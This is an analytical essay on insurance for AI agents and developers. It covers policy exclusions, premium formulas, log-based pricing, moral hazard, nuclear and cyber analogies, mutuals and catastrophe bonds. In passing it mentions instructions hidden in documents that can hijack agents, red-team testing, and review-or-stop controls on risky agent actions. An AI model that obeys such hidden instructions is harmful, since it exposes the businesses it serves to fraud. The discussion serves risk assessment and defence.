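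The Berkley form matters more to our payment companies than the ISO forms. An agent that pays the wrong supplier injures nobody and damages no property, so general liability insurance probably would not have covered the loss anyway. If a client lost money and sued over the company's professional services, Berkley's exclusion could remove cover the company once had.

Nobody yet knows how many businesses have lost cover. ISO's forms in general appear in more than 80% of American property and casualty policies, but RAND had no data on how many insurers had adopted these three. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that state regulators approved over 80% of requests to exclude AI, but some insurers may choose not to use the exclusions. Alana McMullin, a lawyer interviewed by Insurance Journal, expects rapid adoption but thinks that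 broad exclusions could drive customers away and that some insurers will charge extra instead.

Joe Lam, who helped to write the forms at Verisk, argues that without exclusions insurers might refuse a customer altogether. This is plausible, since a restaurant with an AI exclusion can still insure itself against customers slipping on the floor, even if nobody will insure its chatbot. But the restaurant cannot get the chatbot covered again by showing that it is safe, because the exclusion applies to the technology regardless of the evidence.

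### Policies that do not mention AI

With silent cover, the insurer doesn't charge separately for the agent, so the open and closed companies pay the same. Any dispute over a loss will depend on policy wording written before AI agents existed.

Insurers may not realize how much of this risk they already hold. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In another survey, only one business in five said it had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The two surveys had different respondents and questions, so the gap between their results is only suggestive.

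Leung and colleagues compared 55 threats, from false answers to attacks hidden in documents, with 26 insurance items: 14 that affirmatively cover AI, six older kinds of policy, and six exclusions or expected exclusions. Three people independently coded each of the 1,430 combinations as covered, silent, excluded, or without a public position. Leung and colleagues found that insurers were specializing by type of loss, so a company might need several policies to cover one AI agent.

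The map probably overstates how much cover exists, because the coders counted a threat as covered if an insurer's marketing named it, even when they could not confirm that the contract would pay. Leung and colleagues therefore call their count of covered threats an upper bound.

### The loss history is about something else

Insurers normally start from past claims. As a substitute, RAND examined two public databases. One had 713 incidents involving generative AI, of which 599 (84%) were about misinformation and deepfakes. The other had 249 lawsuits, of which 150 (60%) were about intellectual property or how developers had trained their models.

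Neither pattern helps much with an agent that approves payments. Sellers (2026) notes in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* that companies that merely use AI barely appear in these data. Even if every remaining case involved such a company, an underwriter would have only 114 incidents and 99 lawsuits to divide among all industries and kinds of failure.

The mix of claims also depends on how an AI lawsuit is defined. Insurance Journal cites a study by the broker Gallagher in which patent and copyright claims together made up only 23% of AI-related cases. RAND's database was limited to generative AI, which may explain much of the difference. The Gallagher study also found that the number of cases rose by 137% from 2024 to 2025, so an average over several years would understate the current rate.

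### Pricing from tests and features

Trout and colleagues propose a formula that can work before insurers have many claims:

*premium = severity × probability × exposure × system factor × sector factor × common-failure factor / (1 − profit margin)*.

The first three terms give the expected loss. To estimate severity, insurers can use the cost of similar human mistakes, since a leaked customer list does much the same damage whether a person or an AI agent leaks it. They can also hire people to attack the agent and see how much harm they can make it do. Insurers estimate probability with tests that imitate the customer's normal work. Standard benchmarks allow comparisons between models but are too general to price a particular use. Exposure is how much the customer uses the agent, ideally measured from the agent's activity instead of guessed from the customer's revenue.

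The remaining factors adjust this figure. Suppose an agent handles 100,000 tasks a year, tests suggest one failure in 25,000, and each failure costs $5,000. The expected loss is $20,000. If the underwriter uses a factor of 0.8 for good safeguards, 1.5 for working in finance and 1.25 for the risk of common failures, and wants a 10% profit margin, the premium is

*$20,000 × 0.8 × 1.5 × 1.25 / 0.9 = $33,300*.

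A closed company that could not prove it had the safeguards would lose the discount and pay $41,700. If the underwriter also rejected most of the company's tests and used a failure probability ten times higher, the premium would be $417,000. Opacity can greatly change the price through the probability estimate, even though the formula has no separate term for it.

The system factor is an example of feature rating, or pricing by characteristics that seem to affect risk. Property insurers already do this in wildfire-prone areas, where they consider how steep the land is, how dense the brush is and what the house is made of. For AI agents, Trout and colleagues would look at how much an agent can do without approval, what a person reviews, and how well the system resists instructions hidden in documents. Defenses that guarantee by design that such instructions cannot take control should earn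 a larger discount than defenses that only look for suspicious text.

Some important features are easy to check. Trout and colleagues describe a "rule of two," under which an agent should have at most two of three powers: reading material from untrusted sources, seeing private data, and communicating with outsiders or making important changes. An agent that reads suppliers' invoices, looks up their bank details and sends payments has all three. Without knowing anything about the model, an insurer could require a person to release the payments.

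Insurers risk counting the same safeguard twice. If the agent was tested with its safeguards on, the failure rate already includes their benefit. A further discount makes sense only if the safeguards also prevent losses that the tests missed, and nobody has the claims data to show how large that benefit is.

Trout and colleagues also recommend "meaningfully lower premiums" for owners who give evaluators deeper access. This would be an explicit charge for opacity, but they do not give a figure. They cite discounts of up to 25% for well-defended customers in cyber insurance and differences of up to about 40% in nuclear insurance. The cheapest audit that Brundage and colleagues priced would cost $300,000. A 25% discount would cover that only if the premium were at least $1.2 million, so most users of AI would need a much cheaper kind of inspection.

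Insurers could get the information from the company that supplies the model. The supplier may already know which version a customer runs, whether the customer has turned off the model's content filter, and which tools the agent uses. With the customer's permission, it could share this with the insurer. The customer could then prove a good deal about its agent without showing anyone its code.

### Losses that strike many customers at once

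The common-failure factor is the hardest to set. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, show why selling more policies does not solve the problem. Let *q* be the probability of a failure that hits every customer in the same year, *S* the average loss per customer in such a year, and *I* the average loss in an ordinary year. As the number of customers grows, the variance of the average loss approaches

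*q(1 − q)(S − I)²*.

The number of customers does not appear in this expression. If *q* is 1%, *S* is $1 million and *I* is $10,000, the expected loss is $19,900 per customer, but the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) stays near $98,500 however many policies the insurer sells. With 1,000 customers, an insurer whose premiums just covered expected losses would collect about $20 million a year and owe $1 billion in the bad year.

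A shared model is the obvious cause of such a year, and Leung and colleagues consider it the clearest new problem that AI creates for insurers. Another possible cause is what RAND calls a "legal shock," in which a court ruling suddenly makes a widespread practice unlawful and many companies face claims at once.

Trout and colleagues think common failures are a small or manageable risk today but expect that to change quickly. For now, they consider it most workable to exclude losses caused by the underlying model. Such an exclusion could remove much of what the customer wanted to insure. For example, the insurer would not pay if an agent invented a supplier's account number because the model tends to invent things, but it would pay if the agent did so because the company had configured it badly.

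After a loss, it may be impossible to tell the two causes apart. An adjuster could send the same request to the model without the company's own software and see whether it makes the same mistake. But models can give different answers to the same request, and the supplier may have replaced the version that failed. So a company without detailed logs could pay for a policy and still be unable to show that its loss was covered.

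### Pricing from activity logs

Xu and colleagues would price each task from the agent's log. They first sort the actions into types, such as reading, writing, paying or deleting. They then score each action on how hard it is to undo, how much it could affect, how uncertain its result is, how late in the task it comes, and how clearly the agent caused the outcome. They multiply the other scores by the first, so an action that changes nothing adds no risk. Finally, they combine the scores with the value of the customer's assets and the terms of the policy to estimate the likely claim.

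The premium is

*(1 + θ) × expected claim + λ × average claim in the worst 5% of cases*,

where *θ* and *λ* are numbers that the insurer chooses.

In a test of the method on 25,000 simulated tasks, the insurer's price was wrong by $17,700 on average when it knew only which AI product the customer used. With the logs and customer details, the average error fell to $569. A flat price overcharged low-risk customers by $17,000 to $20,000 per task and undercharged some financial firms by up to $55,000. In the simulation, the low-risk customers left, which raised the price for everyone else.

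The $569 is less impressive than it looks because the losses were also simulated, using rules that relied on much the same information as the prices. A close match was therefore likely. An expert reviewer accepted 295 of 300 loss labels, but Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this does not confirm the dollar amounts.

A more realistic check used records from coding agents. In pairs of one bad run and one good run, the log score ranked the bad run as riskier about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A neural network trained on the agents' actions reached 68%, but Xu and colleagues preferred the simple score because they could explain it to customers. Logs of this kind are a fairly weak guide to which runs will go wrong.

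The average claim in the worst 5% of cases was the same under every pricing method. It fell only when the insurer's system could also send a risky action for review or stop it. On 1,000 real coding records, these controls cut the average by 72%, to about $3,100, and 18.8% of tasks were reviewed. The pricing result follows almost directly from the setup, because the simulated customers did not change their behavior when their premiums changed, whereas real customers might.

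Control can still lower the premium. Suppose the expected claim is $1,000, *θ* is 0.2 and *λ* is 0.3. If the average claim in the worst cases is $11,000, the premium is $4,500. If reviews reduce that average to $3,100 without changing the expected claim, the premium falls to $2,130. The reviews would be worth buying if they cost less than the $2,370 saved.

Accurate logs did not keep the insurer solvent either. With *λ* at 1, charging for the worst cases raised the simulated solvency rate from 4.5% to 79.8%, but fewer customers bought cover at the higher price. Xu and colleagues limit their method to agents with a defined role and fixed permissions. They argue that a general-purpose agent's tasks vary too much for past ones to be a fair guide to future ones, so an insurer should not cover the agent until its owner narrows its role.

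### Do insurers price opacity or refuse it?

The answer depends on which kind of policy the open and closed companies ask for.

| Type of cover | Open company | Closed company | Reward for opening the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | Ordinary premium | The same premium | Perhaps an easier claim after a loss |
| Excluded | No AI cover | No AI cover | None |
| Affirmative, tied to an audit | Cover at a price that reflects the audit | A higher price or no offer | A lower price, or the chance to buy cover at all |

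Only the last row includes anything like a charge for opacity, and it describes a small part of the market. In the largest group, companies pay nothing extra for opacity until there is a claim. The exclusions remove coverage for AI risk in general, so they disadvantage open companies as much as closed ones.

An opacity charge could still emerge without anyone planning it. Suppose three customers have expected losses of $5,000, $20,000 and $65,000, and an insurer that can't tell them apart charges each $30,000. If the safest customer shares its logs and pays $5,000 instead, the average for the other two rises to $42,500. The second customer then has a reason to share its logs too, which leaves the third paying $65,000. This happens only if customers know their own risk and can't edit the logs.

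Liability law can push prices in the opposite direction. A liability insurer pays only when its customer is legally responsible, and an opaque system can make that hard to prove. Many scholars of tort law think that victims of AI will usually be unable to prove negligence or a defect, according to the abstract of a paper by Mark Geistfeld on LexBlog. Suppose the closed company causes $100,000 of harm a year but victims can prove fault for only a fifth of it, so its insurer expects to pay $20,000. If the open company causes half as much harm but victims can use its logs to prove fault for four fifths of it, its insurer expects to pay $40,000, and the safer company would pay the higher premium.

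Many of these scholars favor strict liability, which would make commercial AI companies pay for harm without proof of fault. That would remove the closed company's advantage. Geistfeld, however, argues that the standard case for strict liability is biased. Courts could also presume fault when a company fails to keep logs. Without a rule like these, a liability insurer could have a financial reason to prefer customers whose agents nobody can examine.

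### How much insurers can pay

Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic warned investors in its October 2026 prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed the insurance industry's capacity. Companies list many remote dangers in such documents, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is little evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. The company's past losses are more informative. Its insurance did not fully cover a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, which was 30 times the highest limit that Trout and colleagues found on standalone AI policies. Anthropic has also promised to cover some losses of other parties without any cap, so its obligations could exceed any policy limit.

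CSIS, a Washington think tank, cites a Geneva Association study finding that generative AI fails three of nine traditional tests of insurability and strains five more. Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, two American law professors, consider fears of uninsurability exaggerated. The growth of affirmative cover supports their view for everyday losses, and Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer limits in the billions by 2030 if they cooperate. Neither point is much evidence that insurers could cover a disaster that strikes thousands of customers in the same week.

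Whether a company's potential loss is insurable depends partly on its own controls. In the earlier example of forged invoices, the €96 million loss exceeds the limits of the largest standalone policies, but if staff can reliably stop the agent in time, the loss will be smaller and well within those limits.

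## Do risk-based premiums make insured firms safer?

If the payment company with the closed agent could cut its premium by opening the agent or adding safeguards, it would have a reason to do both. But insurance also creates moral hazard, because a company has less reason to prevent damage when its insurer pays for most of it. Insured firms become safer only if the insurer's discounts and conditions outweigh this effect, and scholars have argued for years about how often they do.

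### The dispute over insurers as regulators

Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue made the optimistic case in a 2012 article, *Outsourcing Regulation*. As Trout summarizes it, an insurer has to do much of a regulator's work, such as estimating how much harm an activity causes and deciding which precautions are worthwhile. American car insurers tested how well cars survived crashes long before the federal government did, and they lobbied for compulsory airbags.

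Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that if an insurer pays to make a customer safer, a rival that spent nothing can offer that customer a lower price. A liability insurer can also save money without preventing harm, by helping its customer escape legal responsibility. Trout cites research finding that insurers covering employers against discrimination claims mostly coached them to avoid lawsuits.

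Studies of car insurance support both sides. One that Trout cites found that American drivers who let their insurer monitor them became 30% safer. Another found strong evidence that car insurance makes drivers less careful.

### When insurance does more good than harm

Trout, who works for AIUC, published a framework in December 2025 meant to explain why the results vary. It starts with how careful a firm would be without insurance. If the firm already takes the right amount of care, an insurer can only make things worse. An insurer can help only if something has distorted the firm's incentives and the insurer corrects more of that distortion than it adds through moral hazard.

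Suppose a developer should spend $10 million a year on safety but spends only $6 million because it could never pay for a major disaster. Buying insurance further weakens its own motive to prevent accidents, which cuts that spending by $3 million. If the insurer's discounts and conditions add $5 million, the developer spends $8 million, which is still too little but makes the public safer than it would be without the policy. If they add only $1 million, the developer spends $4 million, and the public would have been safer without the policy.

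A shortage of assets is one of several distortions that Trout finds among the leading AI developers. They race for customers and spend too little on safety research that would also help their rivals. Their founders tend to be optimists. The government might rescue the developers after a disaster.

He expects insurers to have the most effect on rare catastrophes that hurt outsiders. Customers can leave a company whose product keeps failing, but people who never chose the product have only the law to protect them. The research he cites on pollution insurance roughly fits this. Insurance helped little at best with small, frequent pollution and sometimes made it worse, but it seems to have reduced harm from oil spills and leaking storage tanks. On this view, insurance would improve safety less at our payment companies, whose clients would notice missing money, than at a developer whose model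 could damage a power grid.

### What happened to Michigan's fuel tanks

*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) reports the best natural experiment. In the late 1980s, the US government began requiring owners of underground fuel tanks, most of them gas stations, to show that they could pay to clean up a leak. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana each created a public fund that paid for cleanups. Owners typically paid such funds about $100 a year per tank, whatever its condition, and fuel taxes covered most of the cost.

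By the mid-1990s, the funds in Michigan and Illinois were insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 tank owners there had to buy private insurance, which cost much more for risky tanks. One large insurer's base premium in 2004 ranged from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old.

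The table shows the average number of leaks each year per 100 facilities.

| State | Cover after mid-1995 | 1990–94 | 1996–2003 | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Private, priced by risk | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois | Public, flat fee | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana | Public, flat fee | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Leaks fell everywhere, partly because federal rules required owners to protect old tanks against corrosion by the end of 1998. But Michigan's rate fell by 1.53 more leaks per 100 facilities than Illinois's. Yin and colleagues calculate that this extra decline meant more than 3,000 fewer leaks over eight years and saved about $400 million in cleanup costs.

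That figure is probably too high. Michigan started with more leaks, so the same percentage decline would have removed more leaks there even without the new insurance. If Michigan's rate had fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, it would have reached 3.50. The actual rate of 2.56 was 27% lower, or about 2,000 leaks prevented. Using Indiana's percentage gives about 1,600, so the effect is still large either way.

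A common problem in research on insurance is that safe and risky customers choose different policies. The study avoids this because nearly every owner used the public fund if there was one, since it was so cheap, and no owner in Michigan could use it after the change.

It also shows how the premiums worked. A station with three 25-year-old tanks could save about $3,300 in premiums by replacing them a year early, while paying for the replacement sooner would cost it roughly $2,700. About half of Michigan's advantage over Illinois came from stations that operated throughout the period, and the other half came from closures. Stations closed at about the same rate in both states, but those that closed in Michigan had been leakier.

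Only one state made the change, so anything else that happened in Michigan at that time could have affected the result. Owners there also had a reason to find and report old leaks while the fund would still pay, which would have inflated the leak rate before the change. And the study measures the combined effect of several changes: average prices rose, prices began to vary with risk, and in 1997 one of three insurers refused to cover old bare-steel tanks without corrosion protection. Nine other states later closed their funds to new claims, and Yin and colleagues suggest repeating the study there.

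A companion paper, *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011), explains why insurance might work better than fines or rules for such businesses. Small firms can escape fines by going bankrupt and ignore safety rules that agencies enforce poorly. An insurer collects its premium before any accident, when the firm still has money.

Fuel tanks were also unusually easy to insure well. An insurer could learn a tank's age, material and number of walls from its paperwork, and engineers already knew that old steel tanks corrode. In a California study, more than 75% of leaks were in tanks or pipes over 15 years old. Leaks were hard to hide for long, because buyers usually tested the soil before buying a station and regulators required a test when an owner removed a tank. A discount for a new tank therefore rewarded something that the insurer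 could verify and that prevented leaks.

### What cyber insurers learned to check

Cyber insurers used to rely heavily on long annual questionnaires, in which customers described their own defenses, to set prices. A company that answered "yes" to a question about backups might not have tested them for years.

Insurers have made progress on the information problem. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, reports that they now scan customers' systems continuously and get information from cloud providers. They have also broadly agreed to require certain controls, including multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) and endpoint detection (software that watches individual devices for attacks).

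It is weaker evidence that customers have become safer. Insurers may require a control because they believe it works, but a company that uses multi-factor authentication is probably careful in other ways too. Measuring the control's effect would require comparing claims from otherwise similar companies with and without it, and Trout offers no such comparison.

Trout relies instead on loss ratios, which are claims divided by premiums. In 2017, despite the enormous NotPetya attack, the ratio for American cyber insurers was only 32.4%. It rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, which Trout attributes to the pandemic, and returned to its earlier level after insurers raised their prices. This shows that cyber insurers can make money, but not that they reduce harm. If claims double from $40 million to $80 million and premiums double from $100 million to $200 million, the ratio stays at 40% while customers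 suffer twice as much harm. Trout also accepts that the ratio is weak evidence of how accurately insurers price individual customers.

In August 2025, Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff argued that AI insurance was likely to repeat the failures of cyber insurance. By Trout's account, they expect that insurers will struggle to judge how safe a particular AI company's technology is and will instead base premiums on cruder facts, such as the company's size and industry. They also describe how some cyber insurers respond to a breach by supplying lawyers who stop outside investigators from sharing their findings with the customer, so that the findings can't be used in court as evidence of negligence. The customer then has a better chance of winning in court but doesn't learn how to prevent the next attack.

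Econofact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?* (2026) also compares AI insurance with cyber insurance. As cyber incidents accumulated, insurers got better at covering the risks and recommending safeguards, although assessing a customer could require intrusive access to its internal systems. The article expects AI to be harder for insurers because the technology is more complex and changes quickly.

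Trout points out that AI does have one advantage for insurers. They can attack an AI system in tests, cheaply and many times over, whereas nobody can stage thousands of meltdowns at a nuclear plant. But this helps only if the owner gives the insurer access and the tests resemble real use. A company that gives access is therefore easier to insure, while one that doesn't will probably get the crude pricing that Schwarcz and Wolff predict.

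### Nuclear power's two layers

Supporters of AI insurance cite nuclear power more than any other example. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American plants have two layers of liability cover. In the first, an operator must buy as much private insurance as is available, which was $500 million per site in 2024. If an accident costs more than that, the operators of all the country's reactors share the excess, up to a standard maximum of about $158 million per reactor in 2024. With about 95 reactors, the second layer comes to roughly $15 billion.

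In the first layer, American Nuclear Insurers, which has a monopoly on some of the required cover, employs nuclear engineers and regularly inspects plants. According to Trout, it adjusts premiums by an Engineering Rating Factor set by these inspections. The 40% differences in nuclear premiums mentioned earlier suggest that a poor result can raise a plant's premium substantially.

By contrast, the second layer's maximum is the same for a well-run reactor as for a badly run one, so it gives an operator little direct reward for its own good record. But it gives every operator a reason to worry about the others. In a newsletter, Reddy traces the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that regulates its own members, partly to this fear of paying for someone else's negligence.

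Suppose better supervision of one weak plant cuts its yearly chance of a disaster by one in 1,000. The expected payment for every other reactor then falls by up to $158,000 a year. That saving probably isn't enough to persuade one operator to send its own inspectors, but across the industry the savings add up to about $15 million, which would pay for a good deal of shared inspection.

Trout reports that critical safety incidents at American nuclear plants have fallen by more than a factor of ten and gives insurers much of the credit. He also notes that by the 1970s insurers were estimating one serious incident in every 400 years of reactor operation, which proved roughly right, whereas a government report had estimated one in 20,000. This is good evidence that insurers can price a rare risk from very little data. Their effect on plant safety is harder to judge, because government inspectors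 supervised the same reactors and no similar plants operated without the private insurers, so there was no comparison group like Illinois.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a similar system for AI. The developer alone would be liable for certain catastrophes, up to a limit, and would have to buy insurance. Nobody would have to prove the developer was at fault, so the insurer would have much less reason to spend money on lawyers instead of safety. The limit would make the risk easier to insure, but would also give the developer less reason to prevent the very largest disasters.

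### Can crude premiums still help?

Trout argues that even if Schwarcz and Wolff are right about pricing, a premium that ignores how careful a company is can still lead the company to do less of a risky activity, provided that the premium rises with the amount of activity.

For example, suppose a company's AI agent handles 100,000 tasks a year and causes an average of $2 of harm per task, none of which the company currently pays for. The company earns only $1 per task on 30,000 of them. If an insurer charges $2 per task, the company will stop using the agent for those 30,000 tasks. It will lose $30,000 in earnings and avoid $60,000 of harm, although the agent will be no safer than before.

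The argument is sound, but the benefit is limited. A more careful company whose agent causes only 50 cents of harm per task would pay the same $2 and give up 30,000 tasks that were worth doing. Neither company would gain by adding a safeguard, since the price would stay the same. The tasks that companies drop are also the least profitable, which may not be the most dangerous. A premium based on annual sales would have much less of this effect, because it would hardly change if a company gave its existing agent more power.

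Insurance could even increase the use of AI. CSIS wants insurance to speed up AI adoption, since cover can reassure companies that would otherwise avoid agents. If 50 cautious companies start using agents because they can insure them, total activity may rise even though each company pays by the task. This may well be good for the economy, but it weakens the case for using crude premiums to limit AI use.

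A crude premium's more basic flaw as an opacity charge is that it treats the open and closed companies alike, so the closed company pays nothing extra for its secrecy.

### A mutual insurer for AI developers

A mutual is an insurer that its customers own. Trout finds that nearly all the best-known successes of insurers as private regulators involve mutuals, because the owners benefit directly when losses fall. Nuclear power operators formed a mutual called Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers some of their risks.

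*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist, 2026), the latest proposal for AI, recommends that the developers of the most advanced models insure one another through a mutual. The mutual would enforce safety standards, organize peer reviews of incidents and pool safety research. Dattani and Kvist co-founded AIUC, which could benefit from a larger market for AI insurance.

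In Trout's earlier work, such a mutual would base premiums on each developer's risk and activity, and no single member would control its board. Developers could lend it engineers, which might ease insurers' shortage of expertise. In his preferred version, the law would require the leading developers to carry at least $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes. It would also forbid them to use a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. If the developers failed to organize a mutual, the government could make insurance companies create a joint pool, probably with higher premiums.

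The first difficulty is the mutual's small size. If five members each paid $100 million a year, it would have $1.5 billion after three years without claims, which is less than one $2 billion loss. It would need to buy reinsurance or bill its members after a disaster, as nuclear power's second layer does. But that layer collects from the operators of about 95 reactors, while five AI developers might all lose customers and investors in the same week, just when the mutual needed their money. Trout concedes that pooling isn't very effective for rare, severe losses, and that the main benefit would be the mutual's incentive to prevent them.

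The members might also go easy on each other, because a developer that reviews a rival's incident may later have its own incident reviewed by that rival. LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes a related conflict in proposals for private certification, under which developers would typically choose and pay their certifiers. The mutual's members would have more to lose than a certifier, because they would pay part of the claim if a weak standard led to a disaster.

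Their share of the claim might still be too small to make members support a stricter standard. Suppose the standard would cost each of five members $10 million a year and cut the yearly chance of a $20 billion disaster by half a percentage point. It would prevent an expected $100 million of harm a year, twice its total cost. But the mutual covers only the first $2 billion, so its expected claims would fall by only $10 million a year, or $2 million per member. Members who compared only their premium savings with the cost would vote against the standard, even if they had no wish to protect each other.

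Reputation could change the vote, because a disaster at one developer might damage the whole industry, as the Three Mile Island accident damaged nuclear power. In the example, each member would support the stricter standard if it expected the disaster to cost it at least another $1.6 billion in lost value, which is less than 1% of the value of a $200 billion developer. Shared reputation could therefore give members a stronger reason to be strict than their premiums would. It could also give them a reason to hide an embarrassing incident, so outsiders would need access to the mutual's findings. Trout warns that if liability depends on negligence, an insurer that covers the whole industry can keep claims low by keeping standards low, because courts often judge a company by its industry's normal practice.

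Developers may also hesitate to show a rival's engineers how their models work. A joint pool run by outside insurers would reduce that problem, though it would have less access to the developers' expertise. An alternative proposal in Lawfare would make developers jointly liable for catastrophic damages that the responsible firm could not pay. That would also give them a reason to monitor one another, but someone would still have to secure the access they need to do so.

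### When the insurer cannot inspect the risk

Like a fuel tank, some parts of an AI system are easy for an insurer to check, such as a cap on payments or a rule that an employee must release them. It is also fairly obvious how these controls reduce losses. Discounts for them could plausibly work as they did in Michigan, and the closed company could earn them too.

Other risks are harder to check. For example, nobody can tell from a model's documentation whether a new kind of forgery will fool it. An insurer that still offers discounts has to base them on something easier to check, and customers will buy whatever earns the discount. Suppose a content filter costs $10,000, earns a $50,000 discount and prevents almost no losses, while retraining the agent would cost $40,000 and prevent many losses but earn no discount. The company will buy the filter. The public is then worse off than if the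 company had no insurance, because being insured has made the company less careful and the discount has not offset this by making the agent safer.

In that situation, the insurer may do better to cover less of the loss, as Shavell's analysis of unobservable care suggests. It could make the closed company pay the first $500,000 of each $1 million failure and the open company only the first $50,000. The closed company would then spend $300,000 on retraining if that prevented one failure a year, but it would not do so with a $50,000 deductible.

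The higher deductible would be an opacity charge that the company paid only when its agent failed. Closed companies with good agents would therefore pay much less than those with bad agents, even though the insurer could not tell them apart. But the higher deductible works only if the company can afford its $500,000 share.

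## Could catastrophe bonds price AI risks that insurers refuse?

A higher deductible doesn't help when a loss is too large for both the company and its insurer. Insurers that face such losses from hurricanes can turn to investors, who have far more capital than reinsurers. The National Academies' *Introduction to Natural Catastrophe Reinsurance* (2025) puts reinsurers' capital at about $750 billion and institutional investors' at about $80 trillion.

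Some researchers want AI developers to sell catastrophe bonds. Investors would presumably demand a higher return from a developer whose systems they couldn't assess, and the extra return would be a charge for opacity set by the market.

### How the money moves

The company that wants protection (the sponsor) sets up a special purpose vehicle, a separate company that exists only for this deal. Investors buy bonds from the vehicle, which keeps their money in safe assets as collateral. Each year the sponsor pays the vehicle a premium, which the vehicle passes on to the investors as a coupon. The investors usually also get the interest on the collateral, so the sponsor's payment is called the spread. If the trigger occurs, the vehicle releases some or all of the collateral to the sponsor. Otherwise the investors get it back at the end of the term, typically after about three years.

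Beazley, an insurer that sells cyber cover, raised $300 million in late 2025 through PoleStar Re, a Bermuda vehicle. It sold three tranches, or slices, with different levels of risk. According to Artemis, a news site that follows these bonds, investors in the safest tranche start to lose money if a cyber event costs $1 billion. They would lose about half their money at $1.2 billion and all of it at $1.4 billion. The initial estimate was a 0.98% chance a year of an event costing at least $1 billion, and an expected loss of 0.82% of the investors' money. The riskiest tranche, of $60 million, had an expected loss of 2.05% and, according to Artemis, a spread of 10.5%. Beazley pays $6.3 million a year for that tranche, about five times the expected loss of $1.23 million.

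An accident that creates claims against a developer may also wipe out the equity that capital requirements make it hold, but the government bonds held as collateral in the catastrophe bond's vehicle would still be there. But the contract would need to pay victims directly. An ordinary catastrophe bond pays its sponsor, and if the sponsor were a bankrupt developer, its other creditors might get to the money first.

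Full collateral is also expensive. An insurer can use the same dollar to back many policies that are unlikely to produce claims at the same time, while a bond needs a dollar of collateral for every dollar of cover. Trout and colleagues say this is why such bonds supply only about 0.5% of the cover in the cyber market.

### What should release the money?

Sponsors have used three main kinds of trigger. The Geneva Association's list of cyber bonds includes an example of each.

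| Trigger | Example | Advantage | Difficulty for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sponsor's actual losses | Beazley's PoleStar bonds | The payment matches the loss | Someone must prove that the AI system caused the loss and that the sponsor owes it |
| A measured event | Hannover Re's $13.75 million bond on the length of outages at a major American cloud provider | Quick payment and little to argue about | The event may not match the harm |
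| Total losses across an industry | Swiss Re's Matterhorn bond | Nobody has to decide which company was at fault | Careful developers share the cost of careless ones |

Suppose a developer sells a payment agent to thousands of companies, and one forged invoice fools every copy, causing $3 billion in losses. A bond based on actual losses might pay only after courts had decided how much of this the developer owed, which could take years. A bond that paid whenever the agents sent more than $1 billion to newly opened accounts could pay within days, but it would pay nothing if the agents leaked suppliers' bank details instead.

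A measured trigger can also reduce what investors charge for opacity. If the bond pays when a cloud service goes down, investors can study past outages without learning much about the provider's software. That makes the bond easier to sell, but it gives the provider less reason to let outsiders examine its systems. If the trigger is based on actual losses, investors depend on the sponsor's care and records, so they have more reason to demand that the sponsor be careful and share its records.

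Payouts also depend on how a bond defines a single event. Man Group, an investment manager, argued in July 2026 that existing cyber bonds should withstand the turbulence caused by Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding security flaws. According to Artemis' *Catastrophe bonds and insurance-linked securities news*, it reasoned that these bonds cover single events above a high threshold. If criminals used such a model for 100 separate attacks costing $50 million each, the total would be $5 billion and a bond like Beazley's might pay nothing. This reassures investors, but a government that wanted cover for AI disasters would need a bond that covers total losses over a year. Chubb, another insurer, sold the first cyber bond of this kind in late 2025.

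### A plan for five developers

*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, a January 2026 article in AI Frontiers by Daniel Reti and the law professor Gabriel Weil, proposes catastrophe bonds for the leading AI developers. Reti works for Exona Lab, which has a commercial interest in AI risk ratings. Each developer would pay a base coupon plus a surcharge that varied with a Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent score of its safety practices. To attract investors, developers would have to publish measures of risk and submit to outside audits. Regulators could also require a minimum amount of cover as a condition of a license.

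The plan assumes an expected loss of 2% a year and multiplies it by a "risk multiple" of 4 to 6 before adding it to the base:

*coupon = 2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%*.

If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the $50 million total would support between $357 million of collateral at 14% and $500 million at 10%. This matches the plan's range of $350 million to $500 million.

The plan's arithmetic is right, but its multiple is higher when calculated the way the market usually does, by dividing the whole spread by the expected loss. That method gives a multiple of 5 to 7, compared with the historical range of about 2 to 5 that AI Frontiers cites. A multiple of 4 to 6 calculated the same way would give a coupon of 8% to 12% and collateral of $417 million to $625 million.

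The 2% expected annual loss matters more, and it is a guess. If investors expected to lose 5% a year, the same formula would give a coupon of 25% to 35%, and $50 million would support a bond of only $143 million to $200 million. The $10 million payments are also an estimate of what developers might tolerate, so the size of the bond isn't based on how much harm their systems could do.

That harm could be far larger. Trout, who works for AIUC, and colleagues imagine an AI disaster that causes about $100 billion in direct damage. They think it could cost the American economy several trillion dollars over five years if insurers withdrew cover and investors fled. Weil also contributed to their report. Bonds worth $500 million would pay half a cent for each dollar of the direct damage. By AI Frontiers' estimate, the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years, which would still pay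 only 3 to 5 cents per dollar.

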